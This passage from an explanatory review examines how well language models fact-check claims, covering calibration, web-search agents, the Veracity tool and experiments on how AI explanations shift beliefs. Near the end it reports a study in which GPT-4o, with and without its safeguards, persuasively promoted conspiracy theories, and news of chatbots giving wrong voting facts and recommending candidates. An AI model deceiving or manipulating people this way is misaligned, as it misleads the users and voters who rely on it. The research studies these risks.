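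Distance from 50 is also an odd measure of agreement. Scores of 10, 90, 10 and 90 look as confident as four scores of 90, although two of them indicate that the claim is false. Rivera and colleagues also tried measuring agreement directly, as the share of repeated scores that match a reference score. Combined with stated confidence, this measure had an ECE of 0.119.

GPT-4's stated confidence did carry some information. The model was right 68.6% of the time when it put its certainty above 50 out of 100, compared with 52.1% below that. Combining signals has also helped elsewhere. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) combined a model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning, and the resulting measure had a lower ECE than stated confidence on three fact-checking datasets.

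### Asking for the missing context

The person asking about a claim sometimes knows what it leaves out. *Uncertainty Resolution in Misinformation Detection* (Orlovskiy, Thibault and colleagues, 2024) sorts the 1,030 Hard and Impossible statements in LIAR-New by the most important information missing from each. Five categories cover 97.2% of them: the speaker or person, the place, the date, the text or subject the statement refers to, and evidence such as a photo or video.

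The team then simulated a conversation. One copy of GPT-4 picked a category and asked a question about it, and another copy, playing the user, answered from PolitiFact's article. The first copy then rated the statement and was allowed to answer "0.5".

When GPT-4 was free to decline, it gave a definite verdict on 16.7% of the statements without asking a question, with a macro F1 of 71.8 on those. After asking one, it still gave a verdict on only 22.7%, but the macro F1 on those rose to 85.4. These scores cover only about 172 and 234 statements, few of them true. The evidence for this improvement is stronger when GPT-4 had to choose between true and false, because it then gave verdicts on at least 90% of the statements, and the macro F1 still rose from 56.5 to 68.9.

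Two raters who did not know which method had produced each question judged that users could answer 89% of the category-based questions, against 51% of those from a generic prompt. One statement linked vaccines to the death of a four-year-old who had appeared on vaccination posters. The category-based question was which child this was, and the simulated user gave a name. The generic question was a request for any details, and the simulated user replied that the boy had died of pneumonia, not vaccination. That reply reveals the verdict, which a real user who wanted the claim checked would be unlikely to know. Orlovskiy and colleagues did not test the method with real users.

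The user is not always the best source of missing information. Team members reviewed 100 statements and chose the user over a web search for 94% of those that lacked a photo, video or recording, but for only 41% of those that lacked a date.

### Other languages, versions and countries

GPT-4's macro F1 with the binary prompt fell from 68.8 on LIAR-New to 61.8 on its French translations. Pelrine and colleagues suggest that the language may change how the model fills in missing context, so that "the president" means the French president rather than the American one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the score also fell from 73.7 to 66.1 on Possible statements, where the model doesn't need to fill in missing context.

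In English, the model tended to treat claims as being about the United States. It cited US figures for a claim about abortions "in this country", for example. This habit usually improves its results on PolitiFact's statements, which mostly concern US politics, but it would mislead users in other countries.

Results also changed when OpenAI updated the model. With the binary prompt, accuracy on LIAR fell from 66.5% for the March 2023 version to 56.0% for the June version. Since 56% of LIAR's test statements count as true, the June version did no better than a program that always answered "true". A prompt that asked for a written analysis before the score seemed steadier, falling from 68.4% to 64.9%. But when Rivera and colleagues used the same wording, they measured 57.3% for the June version, which failed to give a number for more than a fifth of the claims. The two papers may have handled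 replies that lacked a number differently.

An open model, which anyone can download and run, does not change without notice. In *Comparing GPT-4 and Open-Source Language Models in Misinformation Mitigation*, Vergho, Godbout and colleagues (2024) found that Zephyr, a small open model, had a macro F1 of 63.2 on LIAR-New with the analysis-first approach, close to GPT-4's 65.5. Zephyr had an advantage on LIAR-New because its training data extended past the dates of the statements. On LIAR, where that made no difference, Zephyr's accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 68.4% for GPT-4.

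Other models were less dependable. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, was right on about half of LIAR's statements. GPT-3.5, then a popular, cheaper alternative to GPT-4, had macro F1 scores on LIAR-New from 44.1 to 63.2, depending on the version and prompt. With one version, two prompts with nearly the same meaning scored 63.2 and 54.5. Papers may therefore disagree about whether language models can detect misinformation partly because their prompts were worded differently.

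### Do newer models do better?

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on 6,137 PolitiFact claims. Without search or other evidence, the models had macro F1 scores between 14 and 38. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, did best, but reasoning helped only modestly overall. Three of the four reasoning models outscored their standard counterparts, by about six points on average, and the fourth scored three points lower.

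These scores look far worse than GPT-4's in 2023 mainly because the models had to pick PolitiFact's exact rating out of six. GPT-4 also scored only 28% accuracy on LIAR with six labels, against 65% with two. The line between "False" and "Pants on Fire" depends on how ridiculous a claim seems. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

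The models could also answer "Not enough information". In tests where DeVerna and colleagues supplied summaries of fact-checks, the models often gave a verdict even when the relevant summary was missing. This is a rough test of whether a model abstains when it should, because it might know the answer without the summary.

*How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports higher figures, with GPT-4o flagging between 88% and 99% of false passages written by another model. These figures should be read with caution because the measure counts only false passages, so a model that labeled everything misinformation would score 100%. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model caught more of the simplest factual errors than one 24 times its size, which suggests that the measure partly reflects how readily a model labels a passage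 as misinformation.

Another approach is to judge a claim from the model's internal activity instead of its answer. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 ways to score a claim without a search. Methods that use internal activity generally did better than those based on the probabilities of the model's output words, but they need access that closed models do not offer. They also assume short, unambiguous claims, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", and so do not address missing context.

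The best recent models express uncertainty well on some tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics and spatial reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. But newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, much worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence.

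*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (November 2026) tests stronger models on a different task, naming the author of a text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 5.1%, and its average confidence was 43% although it was right only 5% of the time.

A language model's confidence can become unreliable when questions get harder. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested five recent models on medical questions and measured how often they were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, where chance is 50%. On one of the easier question sets, three of the models scored above 80%. On specialist questions, the five ranged from 41% to 61%, and their accuracy also fell, to between 31% and 58%. An automated fact-checker that searched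 for evidence only when its confidence was low could therefore skip the search on the claims it was most likely to get wrong.

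## What does web search add, and does the lab's public tool help people check facts?

Web retrieval lets a language model search the web for evidence before it gives a verdict, which could supply facts that the model did not learn in training. In 2023, Pelrine and colleagues estimated how much this might help by giving GPT-4 each LIAR-New statement along with PolitiFact's article about it, instead of having it search. A program first deleted the last sentence containing "true", "false" or "pants", and everything after it, to remove the article's verdict, which almost always comes at the end.

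Two versions of GPT-4 scored about 91 macro F1 with these articles. The March 2023 version scored 78.7 with an article and 60.5 with the same prompt but no article. So GPT-4 could usually follow a fact-checker's argument to its conclusion. PolitiFact's staff had already done the harder work of finding evidence and weighing sources that disagree. Pelrine and colleagues call the conditions unrealistic because the ideal article may not exist.

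### Dividing the work between two models

In *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024) built a system that has to find its own evidence. It uses two language models, and only the second can access the web.

1. The main model reads the statement, works out what it needs to know, and writes "SEARCH:" followed by a query.
2. A program passes the query, but not the original statement, to the second model, which searches the web and summarises the results.
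3. The program adds the summary to the main model's conversation.
4. The main model writes another query, up to a limit of ten, or gives an explanation and a verdict of true or false.

According to one statement, oil and gas prices in June 2008 and March 2022 showed that oil companies were price gouging. The main model's first query was for the price of oil in June 2008, and the summary gave figures of about $132 to $140 a barrel. Its second query, for March 2022, returned figures of $100 to $116. The model then defined price gouging without searching, attributed the high prices in both years largely to world events, and rated the statement false.

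The verdict is defensible, because high prices alone don't prove gouging. But the model never looked up the price of gas, although it first planned to collect both prices. A list of sources and a fluent explanation can hide a gap in the research. Most checks were shorter than this one, and the model averaged between one and two searches per LIAR-New statement.

### How much the search helped

On a random sample of 588 LIAR-New statements, search raised the macro F1 of a January 2024 version of GPT-4 from 58.9 to 71.7. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, rose from 64.1 to 71.3, while Vicuna, a weaker open model, did not improve. The web-connected model scored 63.9 on its own, so pairing it with GPT-4 worked better than using either alone.

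Tian and colleagues report that web search raised scores by as much as 20 points, but that figure comes from an older version of GPT-4 tested on only 100 statements, 11 of them true. The model's score rose from 47.8 to 68.3, with a 95% confidence interval of ±14.5 points around the higher score. The F1 scores for each class imply that the model correctly labelled none of the 11 true statements without search and seven with it. However, the number of false statements it labelled as true also rose, from two to eight, so its total errors fell only from 13 to 12.

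The same calculation for the later GPT-4 shows a more solid improvement. With search, it correctly labelled 40 of the 93 true statements, up from 14, but it also labelled 21 false statements as true, up from 10. Errors fell from 89 to 74 out of 588, and accuracy rose from about 85% to 87%. Macro F1 rose 13 points, mostly because the model had labelled nearly every statement false without search and did so less often with it.

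PolitiFact was by far the most common source, which complicates the result because PolitiFact also supplied the correct answers. When the team blocked the site, GPT-4's score with DuckDuckGo search fell from 70.3 to 66.9, still well above its score without search. This only partially tests how the system would handle a claim that nobody has checked, because other fact-checking sites, such as Snopes, remained available.

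GPT-3.5 scored about 50 when it could search only Wikipedia, compared with 59.3 with no search and 60.3 with open web search that excluded PolitiFact.

Search also improved calibration. For the later GPT-4, expected calibration error fell from 0.090 to 0.065 and the Brier score from 0.124 to 0.111. Much of the improvement in the Brier score reflects more correct verdicts. Always stating 87% confidence would also score about 0.11, so the model's confidence still did little to separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. The team asked GPT-4 to rate the quality of the search results, but its ratings had almost no correlation (−0.02) with whether the final verdict was correct.

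### Where search did nothing or made things worse

The benefit largely disappeared on other datasets. On FEVER-v2, a set of deliberately difficult claims written from Wikipedia, GPT-4 scored 84.7 without search and 84.6 with it, while GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9 to 71.0. On three more datasets, GPT-4 gained half a point or less. Tian and colleagues suggest that the models' training data already covered much of this material. Search can still give users sources to check.

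In their guide to misinformation data, Thibault and colleagues ran the later GPT-4 with and without search on 24 datasets. Search raised the score on 14 and lowered it on 10, and the average change was a loss of about 0.4 points. These were the three largest gains and the three largest losses:

| Dataset | Macro F1 without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| IFND | 42.0 | 56.5 |
| Snopes Fact-news | 81.4 | 90.6 |
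| HoVer | 61.7 | 68.8 |
| Twitter15 | 66.5 | 57.7 |
| Rumors | 80.7 | 69.5 |
| PubHealthTab | 49.3 | 30.8 |

The gain on LIAR-New was 6 points, about half what Tian and colleagues had measured with the same version of GPT-4. Some of the losses may come from outdated or mistaken labels that make a well-supported answer count as an error, but such labels are also a reason to distrust the gains.

Search can also find the wrong context. It sharply lowered some models' scores on LIAR-New statements that did not specify a place. Tian and colleagues suspect that the models had defaulted to treating these statements as being about the United States, which was usually correct, and that the search results pointed to other places. Search helped most when the missing information was a text the statement referred to, such as a law or report.

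### Veracity, from prototype to the Senate

*Veracity* (Curtis, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool built from the two-model system. Godbout, Rabbany and Pelrine were joint advisers. A user pastes a claim into a page that resembles a messaging app. The tool returns a reliability score from 0% to 100%, an explanation, and a list of sources with credibility ratings taken from earlier research on news sites. In the 2025 design, it also advised users whether to share the claim, recommending it only if the score was above 60%. Users could rate each analysis, and approved experts could see which kinds of claims people were submitting.

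Veracity's code is open, so other groups can run or adapt it. But Curtis and colleagues reported neither an accuracy test of the tool nor a trial with users. The earlier experiments can't show how accurate or helpful it is, because the benefit of search varied so much between models and datasets.

After Godbout gave a talk to the Canadian Study of Parliament Group in April 2026, the office of the Senate's Law Clerk and Parliamentary Counsel chose Veracity to help senators and their staff examine claims (Charest, 2026, *Veracity, une IA transparente pour vérifier l'information*). The Senate added the tool to its internal resources in May. IVADO, a Montreal AI research consortium to which Godbout belongs, reported in *Transparent AI to verify information* (2026) that Veracity was open to the public by late August. The Senate's decision shows that it found the tool useful enough to offer, but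 is not evidence that the tool is accurate.

The current version runs on Llama 3.3, an open model Meta released in December 2024. The tool first uses what the model learned in training, then consults outside sources and gives more weight to those with higher credibility ratings. It may report that it could not verify a claim, that the available sources are unreliable, or that the claim is probably inaccurate, but it never calls a claim "completely false". Godbout told IVADO that the team wanted to avoid sounding heavy-handed and to encourage people to check for themselves.

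Godbout also contrasted Veracity with ChatGPT and Claude, saying their users don't really know which sources the chatbot consulted. Both chatbots can link to pages they find, so the difference is smaller than he suggested. Veracity's credibility ratings are more distinctive.

He was open about the tool's limits:

- **French coverage is weaker.** In one French demonstration, Wikipedia came out as the most credible source, which Godbout considered a poor choice for that claim. The same test in English found sources missing from the French results. He blames the smaller number of sources in French.
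- **Source ratings are fixed.** They do not change when a site improves or deteriorates. The team wants to update them using what sites publish and how they link to one another, the approach Kondrup and colleagues tested in *CrediBench*.
- **Answers vary.** The same claim can get a slightly different result when a user submits it again, and the tool struggles with questions that depend on an unstated date.
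- **The team does not control the model.** It can write instructions for Llama, but an American company decided how to train it. Because the model is open, the team can at least keep using the same version.

The single score can also be ambiguous. A claim might get 50% because it is half true or because the tool found little evidence, and a user who reads only the number could not tell which.

### Do AI fact-checks improve what people believe?

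People benefit from a correct verdict only if they believe it, and a wrong verdict does harm if it persuades them. Experiments on other AI tools give some idea of what Veracity might achieve.

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could reduce belief in conspiracy theories soon after a shocking event, when few facts are available. They recruited 472 Americans with conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 with such views about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants either discussed their theory with a chatbot that argued against it, read a list of known facts, or chatted about something unrelated.

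Compared with the unrelated chat, the debunking conversation reduced belief by 7.0 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second. It reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did. Its effects on beliefs about later events were mixed. The conversation's advantage over the list of facts may not carry over to Veracity, which gives a written assessment instead of arguing with the user. But unlike a general list of facts, Veracity's explanations address the user's own claim.

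Another approach, known as prebunking, is to warn people before they meet a false claim. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) tested this on 4,293 registered US voters before the 2024 election. The team, led from Caltech and Washington University in St. Louis, chose five rumours about topics such as hacking and voter fraud. Some participants read an AI-written article rebutting a rumour, and the others read one about remote work. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour. The researchers had adapted this article from the right-wing site Breitbart, according to Savat (2026) in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*.

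Average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 on a scale from 0 to 10 among people who got no warning. It fell slightly, from 4.85 to 4.78, among those who did, so the warning mainly kept the false article from raising belief. The gap of about half a point between the groups had shrunk a week later but was still detectable. People who got the warning were also 0.19 points more confident that officials would count the nation's votes accurately, but this effect had faded by then.

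Articles written entirely by AI worked about as well as those that people had reviewed. But people had refined the AI's instructions, and it used official information on election security, whereas a public fact-checker often has to find reliable information itself.

In these two studies, the AI argued for the better-supported side. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when it argues for the other side. Godbout is also an author of that paper, but Rabbany is not. She is also not an author of a related 2025 paper in *Current Research* about whether leading models attempt to persuade people on harmful topics.

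In the 2026 study's first experiment, 1,092 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief fell by 12.1 points out of 100 when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favor. The two changes did not differ statistically significantly in size, although very large changes were more common among people the model talked out of a theory. Participants also rated the model's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory. GPT-4o with its safeguards in place promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively.

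Belief in the theory fell below its starting level after a second conversation revealed the deception and corrected the false claims. In another experiment, telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while conversations against conspiracies still reduced belief by 11.0 points. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy.

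This research suggests that an AI's explanation can sway people whether or not it is right, so a fact-checker's errors matter as much as its successes. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), by Matthew DeVerna and three colleagues, provides more direct evidence. They showed people political headlines with assessments from an early version of ChatGPT that could not search the web. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its assessments did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by people did.

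ChatGPT's wrong and uncertain answers help explain this. When it wrongly called a true headline false, people believed the headline less. When it gave an uncertain answer about a false headline, people believed the headline more. Veracity's cautious wording could have a similar effect, because some readers could take "could not be verified" as a reason to believe a claim, even though it may be the honest answer. Only a trial with users could show whether Veracity's sources and explanations prevent this.

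### When the evidence itself is false

Search helps only if the model can recognise bad evidence. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write 4,800 false claims and fabricate evidence for each. One copy of the model drafted the evidence, a second looked for weaknesses, and a third rewrote it to remove them. Human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence they reviewed to be credible.

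The researchers then asked seven language models to rate their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 without the evidence to 3.91 with it. Across the models, belief ratings rose by an average of 93%. Asking another model to look for deceptive intent in the evidence reduced the effect. The test was severe because the researchers gave the models the fabricated evidence directly, while a real search might also find accurate reports. But a false story can appear online before any accurate report does.

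General chatbots make mistakes on questions with official answers. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in early November that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates while millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information.

A case from Quebec shows how such errors can arise without anyone trying to deceive. In The Canadian Press' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* (2026), McGill researchers say that chatbots relied on other sources during the province's autumn election campaign because almost all Quebec newsrooms had blocked them from collecting their articles. In the last three weeks of the campaign, 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice came from an error-filled hobby website that its owner had built with AI, though this does not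 mean that 39% of the advice was wrong. An estimated 40% of Quebec voters had asked chatbots for election information.

Veracity's credibility ratings could reduce this risk by giving little weight to an unknown site. But they cannot replace missing news coverage, and Godbout's demonstrations had already shown that the tool finds fewer good sources in French.
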